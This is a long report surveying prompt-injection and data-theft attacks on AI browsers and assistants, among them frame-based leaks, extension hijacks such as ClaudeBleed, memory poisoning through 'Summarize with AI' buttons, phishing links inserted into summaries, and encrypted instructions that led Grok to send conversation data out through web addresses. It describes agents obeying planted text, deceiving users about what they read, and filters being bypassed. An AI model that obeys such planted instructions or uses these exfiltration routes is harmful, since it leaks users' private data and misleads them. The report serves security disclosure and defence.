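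BrowserOS also leaked data when nobody was attacking it. The researchers put a private page in a frame on a public one, then asked the agent to write a summary of the whole page in a text box. The agent copied private information into the box every time. This result is partly due to the set-up, since many real sites block other pages from framing them. When the agent visited the two pages one after the other, with no planted text, it leaked nothing.

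Most of the pages were synthetic, to avoid exposing real people's data. In a smaller test with saved copies of real websites, BrowserOS leaked data in 40 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the model and the pages. The synthetic pages therefore don't seem to have made the attack unrealistically easy.

### Other routes in and out

Frames and forms are only two of the ways in which data can move through an AI browser. In January 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a more general threat model, a description of what an attacker could do and by what route. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides the system into four zones: the agent's conversation with the user, the servers that run the model, the websites the user visits (each a separate zone), and the rest of the internet. Data can cross between them in four harmful ways:

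- **Injection:** text from outside enters the conversation.
- **Context in:** private data from the user's websites enters the conversation.
- **Reverse context in:** something in the conversation changes the user's state on a website, for example by logging in.
- **Context out:** data from the conversation leaves for the internet.

Injection alone can mislead a user. In one document, the company's researchers planted text that made an agent name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. If the user asked for a summary, the same text made the agent describe the document as a guide to butterflies, which hid from the user what the agent had read.

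In one attack, a hostile page contained a passwordless login link for the attacker's account. When the user asked the browser's AI agent to summarize the page, the agent opened the link and logged the user into that account. The user could then type private information into it, thinking the account was their own.

To steal data from another website, an attacker needs injection, context in and context out. The researchers planted instructions telling the agent to open a site where the user was logged in, find a name there and leak it inside a web address, as the Gemini attack had done with meeting titles. This worked because the browser sent the user's cookies with the agent's requests, so the site responded as if the user had visited. On Instagram, the attacker only had to send a direct message and wait for the user to ask for a summary.

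A list of approved sites didn't stop the leaks. The researchers put the stolen data in front of an approved site's name, as though it were a subdomain. The subdomain didn't exist, but the browser still had to look it up, and anyone watching unencrypted lookups could read the data. They also had the agent search Google for the data together with very unusual words. Google gives site owners statistics on the searches that lead to their pages, so an attacker could watch for those words.

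Trail of Bits does not name the products because the companies declined to coordinate on disclosure. That makes its findings hard to apply to any particular browser or to check against later fixes.

### A page that presents its demands as a game

The security company LayerX got an agent to steal login credentials for a server without disguising the instruction as the user's. Its test page, publicised in June 2026, contained a puzzle styled after the video game BioShock, which the user asked the agent to solve. The agent first had to add two and two. The game marked its answer of four wrong, and the agent learned that the right answer was five. Next it had to follow a link and copy the contents of a text box. The link led to the user's GitHub repository, where the box held the credentials. The agent won the game by copying them into it.

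LayerX tried this on Atlas, Comet, Claude for Chrome and three smaller products (Fellou, Genspark and Sigma). All six handed over the credentials, which were in a harmless text file that LayerX had put there itself. LayerX says this happened because an agent that has accepted a fictional setting stops applying its real-world rules. That may be right, but LayerX didn't test a version of the page that asked for the credentials without the wrong sums, so it's difficult to say how much the game contributed. LayerX also gives no attack success rate.

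The game exposes a problem with telling agents to treat web pages only as material to read. A user who asks an agent to solve a puzzle or complete a form wants it to follow the instructions on the page, so the agent has to judge which instructions belong to the task. Opening a private repository clearly isn't part of solving a puzzle, and LayerX argues that asking the user before copying from it would have stopped the attack.

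LayerX reported the flaw to five of the companies in October 2025 and to Anthropic in January 2026. OpenAI fixed it in Atlas, and Perplexity closed the report without acting (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). The three smaller companies didn't respond. Anthropic tried to fix it, but LayerX says the fix failed.

### Extensions that take over the agent

An attacker can also reach the agent through a browser extension. This requires considerably more than a web-page attack, because the user must have installed an extension that is hostile or later becomes so. Once the extension is running, the attacker's commands don't have to be persuasive, because they appear to come from the company that made the model.

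The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes how the company Forever Security used a browser extension to hijack the assistants in those four browsers, as well as Claude for Chrome. Part of each assistant sits in the browser, where it can see the screen and take actions. The model runs on the vendor's servers and sends its commands through one trusted web page. Extensions can't normally command the browser, but they can alter web pages. The researchers' extension used two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also rely on, to insert its own code into the trusted page. The browser then accepted commands from that code.

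The attacker's gains depended on how much the company had allowed the assistant to do. In Chrome the extension could read files on the computer and switch on the camera and microphone, but it couldn't steer the agent. In Edge, Opera Neon and Claude for Chrome it could steer the agent but not read files. In Comet it could do both and also see the browsing history. Unit 42, a security research group that published its own account of the Chrome flaw, warns that a privileged assistant may let attackers issue commands to the core of the browser. Nobody has reported such an attack outside research.

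Claude for Chrome has had several of these problems. In spring 2026, LayerX found that the extension accepted commands from any script running on Anthropic's claude.ai site, without checking who had put the script there. Another extension could therefore send Claude any prompt. Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but LayerX bypassed this by repeatedly sending "Yes, proceed". LayerX named the flaw ClaudeBleed and called it a confused-deputy problem, the same kind of problem that led the compiler to overwrite Tymshare's billing file.

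Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside scripts to nine fixed tasks. Three of these read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. A task starts when someone clicks a particular button, but in July the company Manifold Security showed that a script could fake the click with six lines of code. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person, but the extension didn't check. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists this attack as one of four on agents published within about ten days.

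This is much less serious than ClaudeBleed because the tasks are fixed, so the attacker can no longer choose the words. By default, the user must also approve the task before Claude reads anything. Users who have turned on "Act without asking" mode are not asked for approval, and Manifold raises its severity score for them from 7.7 to 9.6 out of 10.

Manifold classes the flaw as indirect prompt injection, which stretches the term because the prompt is Anthropic's own and the attacker forges only the user's click. A model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would still carry out the task. Manifold says one line of code would fix the flaw. Anthropic received the report on 21 May and closed it, saying the earlier ClaudeBleed report already covered the problem. The Hacker News examined the current version itself and found the flaw still there, with no patch as of 14 July.

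### What the safer browsers give up

Companies have fixed several of these flaws one at a time. The table gives the latest known position for each product.

| Product | Fixed | Unfixed or unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Game attack | OpenAI announced that the browser would close on 9 August 2026 |
| Chrome with Gemini | Extension attack, early January 2026 | Hijacked by Zenity in August |
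| Edge with Copilot | Extension attack, 2 July 2026 | Hijacked by Zenity in August |
| Claude for Chrome | ClaudeBleed, in part | Game attack, after a failed patch; forged click, as of 14 July; hijacked by Zenity in August |
| Perplexity Comet | None confirmed | Game attack, report closed without action; hijacked by Zenity in August |
| Fellou, Genspark, Sigma | None confirmed | Game attack, no response |

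OpenAI is shutting down Atlas but keeping its agent. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reports that the company is moving the agent's browsing abilities into the ChatGPT desktop app. Some are also going into a Chrome extension, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026). In Claude's case, Roesner and Kohlbrenner worried most about the extension, though the risk with OpenAI's depends on which permissions the company requests.

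Brave Leo and Firefox AI Mode are missing from the table because none of these researchers reported breaking them. In early 2026 neither could type into a page, so a planted instruction could make them do little. They also couldn't book a table or fill in a form, which are tasks many people want an agent for. Edge had the same limits during the University of Washington tests, when Copilot replied that it couldn't control pages. By the summer, Forever Security was steering an agent in Edge. Either Microsoft had added abilities or the two teams had tested different modes, but either way Edge no longer belongs with the restricted browsers.

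Several proposals are meant to keep the agent useful while limiting where it can send data. Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent's conversation. An agent that has read nothing from outside could contact any site, and one that has read a single site could contact only that site. After reading two, it could contact none, because nobody could tell which one had influenced its output. This would stop the theft of the man's account number, but it would also stop an agent from comparing prices at two shops and then ordering from the cheaper one.

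Google's design for Chrome restricts the agent to sites related to the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it's unclear how Chrome decides what is related, or whether a hostile page could influence the decision. Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from certain sensitive sites, including banks, which protects users' accounts there but also means the agent can't help with them.

Wang and colleagues built a more permissive system, SOPGuard, and added it to BrowserOS. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin and keeps the labels on any text the agent derives from it. When the agent is about to write text from one site into another, SOPGuard pauses for the user's approval, so a user can still have the agent send a delivery address to a friend. Leaks in the standard SOPBench tests fell to zero, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, though they took 2 to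 6 percent longer.

The labels have a weak point, however, because SOPGuard asks the agent's own model which sources a piece of text came from. An attacker can plant text meant to make the model answer wrongly. When the researchers tried this, handwritten attacks hardly ever succeeded, and optimised ones succeeded slightly more often but took many more attempts. The researchers accept that stronger attacks may be possible.

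SOPGuard also depends on users reading its question and refusing when they should. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite older research showing that people often miss or ignore security warnings and become less careful when they are frequently asked for permission. They see more promise in keeping a separate agent for each site and reserving some sensitive actions for the user. In their paper, they recommend that people avoid AI browsers until such protections exist. Their public guidance is milder. It advises caution, especially with Claude for Chrome, and rates Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but more secure. The Edge rating predates Zenity's attack.

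## "Summarize with AI" buttons that change an assistant's memory

People who avoid AI browsers can still end up giving an ordinary chatbot a stranger's instructions. Some blogs and company websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the reader's assistant and sends it a prompt to summarise the page. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these buttons also send an instruction to remember the company behind the page as a trusted source.

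A hijacked AI browser usually does its damage during one task, but a stored memory can affect an assistant's answers for months. Security researchers use the term "memory poisoning" for attacks in which an outsider gets a false fact or an unwanted instruction into the assistant's memory. The assistant then treats it as the user's own preference.

### How an assistant remembers

A language model doesn't carry anything over from one conversation to the next. An assistant with memory therefore saves notes outside the model, such as "The user is vegetarian" or "The user likes formal replies", and adds some of them to the text the model receives in later conversations.

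*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of saving these notes. In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model calls a memory tool, much as the mail assistant calls a tool that sends email. In other systems, a separate program processes the conversation and selects what to keep. ChatGPT adds every saved memory to a new conversation, while other systems add only those that seem relevant to the user's question. In both cases, the model receives a statement about the user without the web page that led to it.

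### From the click to the recommendation

Most major assistants accept links that contain a request written by whoever made the link. When a user opens the link, the text after "?q=" in the web address appears in the chat box. A recipe site, for example, can offer a convenient link that asks the assistant to scale a dish for twelve people.

Suppose a man reading about cryptocurrency on a financial blog clicks the summary button. His assistant opens with a request to summarise the article and remember the blog as the "go-to source" for crypto and finance in future conversations. (Microsoft found a link with this wording.) The assistant writes the summary and uses its memory tool to add the blog to his saved memories. Several weeks later, he asks whether he should put his savings into cryptocurrency. The assistant retrieves the entry, relies heavily on the blog, and gives him an answer that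 looks like any other.

In some assistants, the man wouldn't have had to press Enter. According to *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), by the security company Tenable, ChatGPT used to submit the text as soon as the page loaded. Tenable reported this in April 2025, and OpenAI released a fix that month, but Tenable found that the problem persisted. In July, OpenAI said it had added protections that rely on a browser label showing whether a request came from another website.

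Microsoft's Copilot normally puts a link's request in the text box and waits for the user to send it. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an undocumented addition to the link that made Copilot run the request immediately. Researchers at Varonis, the security company that also found the Reprompt attack, learned of it by repeatedly asking Copilot why running a request automatically was impossible. They told Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft patched the flaw on 18 August 2026. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

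These fixes let users read the request before they send it, but they don't help someone who presses Enter without reading to the end.

### What Microsoft counted

In its study, published on 10 February 2026, Microsoft reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance, legal services and food. The links opened Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, among others.

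All of the prompts came from real businesses, not criminals. Most were meant to make the assistant remember a site as an authority on some topic, but a few were meant to store whole passages of marketing copy. One came from a security vendor. Another promoted a web address that people could easily confuse with a well-known site.

Microsoft traced the trend to free tools. The marketer Metehan Yesilyurt proposed the method in June 2025 under the name CiteMET, short for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable". In *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, Yesilyurt (2025) called it "SEO for AI memory". SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting websites to rank higher in search results. He offered a free link generator and a plugin for WordPress, the publishing software. LLMrefs' *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* advertises a code package that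 produces links for at least eight assistants. Its sample template is a request for the assistant to summarise the page and remember the brand as an expert, so a site owner only has to fill in the names.

The study is good evidence that companies are trying this. It is much weaker evidence of how common the practice is, because Microsoft doesn't say how many links it examined, and email traffic misses buttons that people click on websites. Microsoft also doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the entry, or how many recommendations changed as a result. It acknowledges that the prompts' effectiveness varied by assistant and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in Copilot.

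Microsoft did not document any harm. Its post gives two hypothetical examples, a business owner who loses the company's reserves in cryptocurrency after taking a poisoned assistant's advice, and a parent whose assistant doesn't mention that a children's game has unmoderated chat. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells security software and the post includes search queries for its Defender customers. This doesn't cast doubt on the count, but it is a reason to treat the statement that "your AI assistant may already be compromised" with caution.

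### Whether a planted memory changes later answers

Pulipaka and colleagues tested each stage of such an attack separately. They hid instructions in documents such as news articles and legal filings, then checked whether the assistant stored a false memory about the user, retrieved it in a new conversation and acted on it. They had one model propose wordings for the instructions and another explain why some failed.

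Attempts to plant a memory that would change the assistant's beliefs or preferences succeeded 64.2 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 99.8 percent on GPT-5.5 when they used the most effective wording and the model controlled its own memory. Commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals to achieve. A cruder attack, which put the instruction in a fake user review, succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on Claude and two GPT models but 62 to 79 percent of the time on Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek.

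When the user's question was related to the planted memory, the system retrieved the memory at least 90 percent of the time, and the retrieved memory influenced between 42 and 85 percent of conversations, depending on the model. When the question was unrelated, the system retrieved it 8 percent of the time or less. A planted entry about cryptocurrency would therefore probably not affect a request for a recipe, but it could well affect the answer when the man asks about his savings.

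The researchers also tried attacks on the live websites, and 24 of 25 worked on both ChatGPT and Claude. They had chosen attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so these figures show that the laboratory results carry over to real products, but they don't measure how often an arbitrary attack would succeed.

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a University of Washington study, examines what happens after an instruction is planted in an assistant's memory. The researchers tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which keep notes about the user in text files. They added a rule to one of these files to recommend an Amex credit card whenever the user asked about money. They then asked for help with everyday spending, held an unrelated session about the user's finances, and asked about spending again. They ran this sequence ten times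 per model.

| Model | Recommended the card at first | Recommended it in the later session | Rule still in the file at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Opus never recommended the card, but it usually left the rule in place. In one example, it warned the user that the rule looked like a prompt injection and asked whether to delete it. Asking first is reasonable when the files belong to someone else, but a weaker model could obey the rule later if it isn't deleted.

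With only ten trials per model, small differences could be due to chance, but the gap between Opus and GPT-5.5 is too large for that. The test may also have been too easy, because the files included another rule requiring the agent to be neutral about brands, a clue that a real user's memory would rarely contain. Both Claude models mentioned the contradiction with this rule when they objected.

The two studies seem to differ on how easily an outsider can write to memory. Gadgil and colleagues tried early on to get the agents to change their own files and found that simple attacks didn't work. Pulipaka and colleagues used optimised wording on assistants with a dedicated memory tool, which probably explains much of the difference.

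A real user's assistant also stores many other memories. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested five memory systems after filling them with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation. Planted memories had less effect in all five because they competed with the harmless ones, but they still reached later tasks in four. They did not reach later tasks in Letta, which had been the most vulnerable system when its memory started empty.

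None of these experiments used a marketer's button, but there are reasons to think a button would work better than text hidden in a document. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) found that planted text succeeded 83.0 percent of the time on Claude Code when written in the first person, compared with 48.1 percent when impersonal. Sounding like the user seems to help, and a button's request reaches the model as the user's. Pulipaka and colleagues also found that instructing the assistant not to form memories from outside documents had little effect on whether it saved things when a user asked directly. The defence should allow such direct requests, but it would probably allow a button's request too.

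### Promotion and manipulation

Yesilyurt proposed the buttons because websites were losing visitors from Google. He compared the method to building an email list, and argued that publishers with good content should have some influence over how assistants cite it. He also suggested that shops run a campaign before Black Friday, so that assistants would already remember the brand when customers asked what to buy.

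Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, by Casey Markee, a consultant to food and lifestyle bloggers, makes a more careful case. Markee condemns hidden text on a web page that tells an assistant to favour the site, but considers a visible pre-filled request closer to a bookmark, because the reader chooses to click and can edit the request before sending it. He adds that the memory belongs to that reader alone, so it doesn't alter the model or anyone else's answers.

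The buttons can also be useful. On Leite's Culinaria, a food blog, readers clicked 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions, 1,640 times to scale a recipe and 1,531 times to adapt one to a diet, but 745 times for a summary. None of these tasks requires the assistant to remember the site. Markee also found no evidence that the buttons make AI systems cite a site more often at scale.

The comparison with a bookmark is fair for buttons labelled "Remember this site", but not for those whose labels mention only a summary. Search Engine Journal, another trade publication, objected to one CiteMET link because nothing about it indicated that it would add anything to the assistant's memory. The full request appears in the chat box only after the click, and someone who wanted a summary has little reason to check it for a second instruction.

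Unlike a bookmark, a memory that names one company as the authority may also lead the assistant to give its competitors less attention. Markee's example of good practice is a request to associate a recipe site with "expertise in air fryer cod recipes" for future reference. Microsoft's list includes a nearly identical request from a health service. The reader hasn't judged either site's expertise, and bad medical advice can do far more harm than a bad recipe.

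### Finding and deleting a planted memory

In ChatGPT, users can see what the assistant has saved under Settings > Personalization > Manage memories, according to Yesilyurt's 2025 instructions. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, the entries are under Settings > Chat > Copilot chat > Manage settings > Personalization > Saved memories, where users can delete single entries or switch the feature off. MemoryX notes that ChatGPT has a separate setting for drawing on past conversations, so someone who deletes a suspicious entry may also want to delete the chat it came from.

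Varonis says most users never look at these lists and many don't know they exist. It gives no survey data, but the claim is plausible because users get so little warning when memory changes. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* (2026) described attacks on Copilot's memory in which the only visible sign in the workplace version was a small "Memory updated" under the user's prompt. Memory was on by default, and changes to it left no entry in the audit logs that companies use to investigate incidents.

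The resulting answers also show few signs of tampering. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an agent produces the expense summary a user asked for but names the wrong company as the recipient because of a planted memory. The task looks finished, so the user has no obvious reason to check the settings. Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. This may reveal the planted entry, but as Gadgil and colleagues point out, the reason a model gives for its behaviour may not be the real cause.

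Microsoft has closed some of the routes into Copilot's memory. Johann Rehberger, who writes Embrace The Red, had earlier planted false memories in Gemini. He then used a document to make the workplace version of Copilot remember that its user was 102 years old and wanted replies in Mandarin. Microsoft reported this fixed in December 2025. That month, Varonis reported that a web page could still write to the personal version's memory when a user asked for a summary. Microsoft patched this in August 2026.

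Rehberger thinks an assistant should save a memory automatically only when the user's message clearly asks for it, and otherwise suggest the memory and wait for approval. This would stop most planted documents from adding memories, but not a button whose text clearly asks the assistant to remember something. However, an app can often tell that a request came through a link from another site, and OpenAI used this to stop such requests from being submitted automatically. An app could also use it to show the proposed memory separately and ask the user before saving it.

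## Scam links and data theft through summaries of emails and web pages

Planted text can also do harm within a single summary, without changing the assistant's memory. Sometimes the summary contains a scam that looks like a message from the assistant. Other times, the assistant sends the user's data to a stranger while preparing the summary.

### False alerts in ChatGPT's window

A language model produces text, and many chat apps use Markdown to turn parts of that text into headings, links and pictures. In Markdown, a few punctuation marks around a phrase make it a heading or a link. Markdown can also give the web address of an image, and the app then downloads the image and displays it in the answer.

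*ChatGPhish*, a report published by the security company Permiso on 29 May 2026, describes how an outsider can use this to put a scam inside ChatGPT. The researchers added a few lines to the introductory page of a software project on GitHub, instructing ChatGPT to end any summary of the page with a notice about the user's account. They then opened the page in Firefox and chose a menu option that has ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT wrote a genuine summary of the project, then told the user that their account had a new device and gave them a link to click. The researchers had chosen where the link led, but it looked like part of ChatGPT's answer, and no label showed where it came from.

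The same text worked on an ordinary web page about Kosovo that the researchers hosted themselves, so the flaw isn't specific to GitHub. Permiso blames ChatGPT for displaying links and images from a stranger's page as though they were its own. It doesn't blame Firefox, which only passes the page's text to ChatGPT.

The researchers tried three versions of the planted text:

| Planted item | What the user has to do | What the attacker gets | Protection outside ChatGPT |
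|---|---|---|---|
| Link in a false alert | Click it | A visitor to a scam page | Address previews, blocklists, and password managers that don't recognise the site |
| QR code in a false alert | Scan it with a phone | A visitor to a scam page | Very little on the computer, because the phone opens the address |
| Image on the attacker's server | Nothing | The user's IP address, browser details and the time of the answer | Very little, because the image loads automatically |

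Loading the image reveals about as much as visiting any website would. Permiso thinks an attacker could still use it to confirm that a particular target had read a particular page through ChatGPT, and then try a more tailored scam.

None of this gives the attacker access to the user's ChatGPT account. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) notes that the attack doesn't compromise ChatGPT itself and that the false alert works only if the user follows it. The title of Permiso's first report to OpenAI mentioned cross-site scripting, an attack that runs an outsider's code inside a trusted website. Permiso dropped the term from the revised report's title, and the published research doesn't demonstrate such an attack. Permiso also gives no success rate, so its screenshots show that ChatGPT could follow the planted text, but not how often it did.

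OpenAI received the first report on 29 April and replied the next day that it couldn't reproduce the problem. Permiso sent a fuller version on 1 May. That version was first marked "Not Applicable" in OpenAI's disclosure programme and later marked a duplicate of an earlier report, which suggests that OpenAI already knew about the flaw. Permiso asked for further discussion on 7 May and published three weeks later. PointGuard AI's *Any Web Page Can Turn ChatGPT Into a Phisher* notes that nobody had confirmed a fix by then.

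Permiso had previously used an email to make Microsoft's Copilot include a similar scam in a summary. Permiso considers web pages more dangerous because they don't have to get past a spam filter and because companies train their staff to be suspicious of email. Web pages do have these advantages, but an attacker can send an email to a chosen victim, whereas someone who plants text on a web page has to wait for a visitor who happens to ask for a summary.

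### What Barracuda found in real phishing emails

Criminals have started sending hidden instructions by email. Barracuda, which sells email security, reported finding malicious prompts inside harmless-looking messages in its *Threat Spotlight* (2025). On 7 October 2026, it described a phishing campaign that combined such prompts with more familiar methods.

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an email that resembled ordinary internal correspondence. The sender's and recipient's addresses were the same, and the message came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that judge a sender by reputation. It carried a locked attachment, with the password in the body. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen login details or malware.

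The hidden text gave the attacker a second chance if an employee ignored the email. If the employee later asked an assistant to summarise the inbox, the assistant might obey the hidden text and describe the email as legitimate or urgent, which could lead the employee to open the attachment.

In another Barracuda example, which needed no attachment, an invoice email contained a hidden instruction for the assistant to list changing a supplier's payment details as a priority action in its summary. An employee who followed that advice could end up paying the attacker. Barracuda also described attempts to make an assistant request a wire transfer or leak data, and a résumé with a hidden instruction for a screening tool to score the applicant ten out of ten.

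The senders hid their text in comments in the email's code, which a mail program doesn't display, or styled it to be invisible. They also used encoded text and zero-width characters. In *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, Arntz (2026) points out that such text reaches the model only if the assistant's software includes it when preparing the email. If the model receives only the visible words, the attack fails, even if the model would have followed the hidden text.

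Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Neither Mascellino nor Arntz reports an assistant that obeyed the hidden text, or anyone who lost money because of it. So the findings are good evidence that criminals are trying this attack, but not that it works.

In July 2026, Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reported a much larger figure from the same company, more than a million phishing attacks with hidden text, but it measures a different technique. Text salting fills an email with harmless words that only a scanner reads, making the scanner less likely to recognise the scam. The words aren't instructions, and the user's assistant has no part in the attack. Hidden prompts can be aimed at scanners too. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) describes a phishing campaign against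 Gmail users in which possible hidden instructions seemed to be meant for automated security tools.

Criminals can also exploit ChatGPT's reputation without any prompt injection. OpenAI lets users publish customised versions of the chatbot, and researchers at the security company Huntress found a real campaign on the ChatGPT website that used one called "Plus 5.6", which sounded like an official model. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) explains that the chatbot sent people to a fake security check, which told them to run a Windows command. The command could install malware with access to their files, screen, webcam and microphone. This method also looks more reliable than a hidden instruction, because the attackers controlled the chatbot and didn't need someone else's to follow their instructions.

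### Whether people trust the assistant's warning more

Permiso argues that these attacks are serious because of what it calls "trust transfer", in which someone who would delete a suspicious email may believe the same claim when it appears in a summary. Apollo Raines, a software developer quoted by Arntz, says "people have learned to distrust the email" but thinks they have not yet learned to distrust their assistant.

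This is plausible, but no published study seems to have compared how many people act on the same security warning in an email and in an assistant's answer. Permiso didn't test its alerts on users either. Two experiments offer indirect evidence.

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to complete security tasks with a chatbot's help. They didn't tell participants that they had manipulated the chatbot to give wrong advice on some tasks. Participants' trust in the chatbot was related to how familiar they were with a task and how confident they were in their own judgement. The remark in the title suggests that at least one person followed advice they believed was wrong. The study was small and didn't compare the chatbot with email, so it can't show how much more persuasive an assistant is than an email.

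The other experiment, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), found that AI summaries in search results had more influence on people who trusted AI more. Compared with a control group, summaries that stressed benefits significantly affected attitudes among people who scored above 3.43 on the study's trust scale, and intentions among those above 4.37. Summaries that stressed harms, which are closer to a security warning, significantly affected intentions among people who scored above 3.45. These results may not apply to scam links, because forming an opinion while reading search results is very different from deciding to click on a link and enter a password.

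Some users are likely to be suspicious. A notice about a new device is out of place at the end of a summary of a software project, and anyone who checks the link will see an unfamiliar address. In an invoice summary, a recommendation to change a supplier's bank details is harder to recognize as a scam, because it concerns what the user asked about. If trust in assistants turns out to be a serious problem, it will probably be with scams like the invoice one.

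In an advisory about a flaw in the workplace version of Gemini, SmarterMSP recommends teaching users to verify any security warning through official channels, whatever its source. For example, someone who saw Permiso's false alert could ignore the link and look for the new device in the account's own settings.

### How a web address carries data out

An assistant can leak a user's data by opening a suspicious link, even if the user never clicks on one. When an app requests a web page, it sends the site's server an address, which can include extra text after the name of the page, such as a visitor's search terms. The server can record every address it receives. If an assistant puts a user's private information in the address, the server's owner gets that information as soon as the assistant makes the request, even if the page is blank.

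Suppose a woman has been asking an assistant about a medical test, then asks it to summarise an article. Text planted in the article gets the assistant to open a web address on the attacker's site, with her name and earlier questions added to the end of the address. The assistant may process this as an ordinary page request, but it reveals information about her health to the attacker.

Permiso's tracking image also made the user's device contact an attacker's server. The attacker had written the image's address in advance, so it contained nothing about the user, and the server received only the technical details sent with any request. To steal the contents of a conversation, the attacker has to get the model to write them into the address. The calendar attack on Gemini worked this way, and Johann Rehberger has been demonstrating related thefts through assistants' code tools since 2023.

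### The encrypted instructions that Grok obeyed

Companies screen web pages for planted instructions before an assistant acts on them. In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI demonstrated a way around such screening in Grok's web chat, which can browse the web and run small programs. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) calls the method "cryptographic context injection". It works roughly as follows:

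1. The user asks Grok to summarise a page.
2. The page contains encrypted text, along with the key and a request to decrypt it.
3. A filter finds no harmful instructions, because it reads the text without decrypting it.
4. Grok decrypts the text with its code tool, and the attacker's instructions appear as the program's output.
5. Grok follows them, writes the user's information into a web address and opens it.

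In the demonstration, the attacker's server received the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and every prompt the user had written in a conversation about health. Grok didn't ask for confirmation. Code and web addresses appeared on the screen while it worked, but no warning appeared that data was leaving.

Most of the AI browser attacks had to make the agent fetch private information from another website, but the Grok attack needed only what was already in the conversation. *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, Rehberger's 2024 account of earlier flaws on Embrace The Red, explains that xAI had added each user's name, handle and region to the text Grok receives, which also contains the user's questions. This made the theft simpler but limited what the attacker could take. Although Adversa AI's headline refers to "chat histories", its description covers only the prompts in the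 current conversation.

#### Why the encryption helped

People have long used simple codes to get forbidden text past an AI company's filters. A model can often read these codes directly, but it has to run a program to decrypt strongly encrypted text. A filter could in principle run the same program, since the key is on the page, but filters that only classify text don't. *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted*, an Ars Technica story, compares such guardrails to putting a safety rail on a dangerous bend instead of banking the road.

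Adversa AI thinks decryption also makes the attacker's instructions look legitimate, because the model gives more weight to the output of a program it has just run than to text on a web page. That may be right, but Adversa AI reports no test in which Grok received the same instructions unencrypted. It also accepts that weaker encoding might get past some filters. It's therefore hard to tell whether the attack succeeded because the filter failed to detect the instructions, because Grok gave more weight to its own program's output, or both.

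Adversa AI doesn't say how often the attack worked on Grok, and notes that a model can refuse to run the code. The company also sells a product that it says stopped the same chain of steps in a coding agent. But it published a video of the theft happening on the live service, which is stronger evidence than a theoretical argument that it could happen.

Encryption hid the instructions in both Grok and Gemini, but only Grok offered a way to send the data out. Rony Utevsky, Adversa AI's lead researcher, told The Register, for *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*, that the data theft doesn't work on Gemini because its code tool has no access to outside websites. He could use encryption there only as a jailbreak, to get instructions for an incendiary weapon. Adversa AI hadn't told Google about this because Google's disclosure programme doesn't cover jailbreaks, but by August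 the jailbreak worked much less often.

Microsoft 365 Copilot had a problem similar to Grok's. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) mentions an attack, made public the same week, in which a secret input led Copilot to leak a password.

#### xAI's response

Adversa AI reported the flaw on 3 June 2026, directly to xAI and through HackerOne, a service that handles such reports. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details and no date for a fix. Adversa AI followed up on 4 and 10 August and received no reply. The attack still worked on 19 August, and Adversa AI published its findings the next day, leaving out the text an attacker would need. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI earlier in the year, did not respond to The Register.

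*Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) reported on 25 August that xAI had still taken no action. It is unclear whether xAI has fixed the flaw since then.

xAI had responded to earlier reports in a similar way. Rehberger spent several weeks in 2024 answering the company's questions about prompt injection in Grok, including a demonstration in which a PDF controlled the assistant's summary and could have supplied a phishing link. xAI then closed all his reports as "Informational". Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, concluded that the company didn't seem to be taking the problem seriously.

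Adversa AI names no victims of the Grok attack, but this is less reassuring than it would be for a phishing scam, where people eventually notice that they have lost money or an account. Someone whose conversation leaked this way would have seen only the summary they asked for and some technical text, so they would have had little reason to report anything.

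## False web content repeated by AI search and shopping assistants

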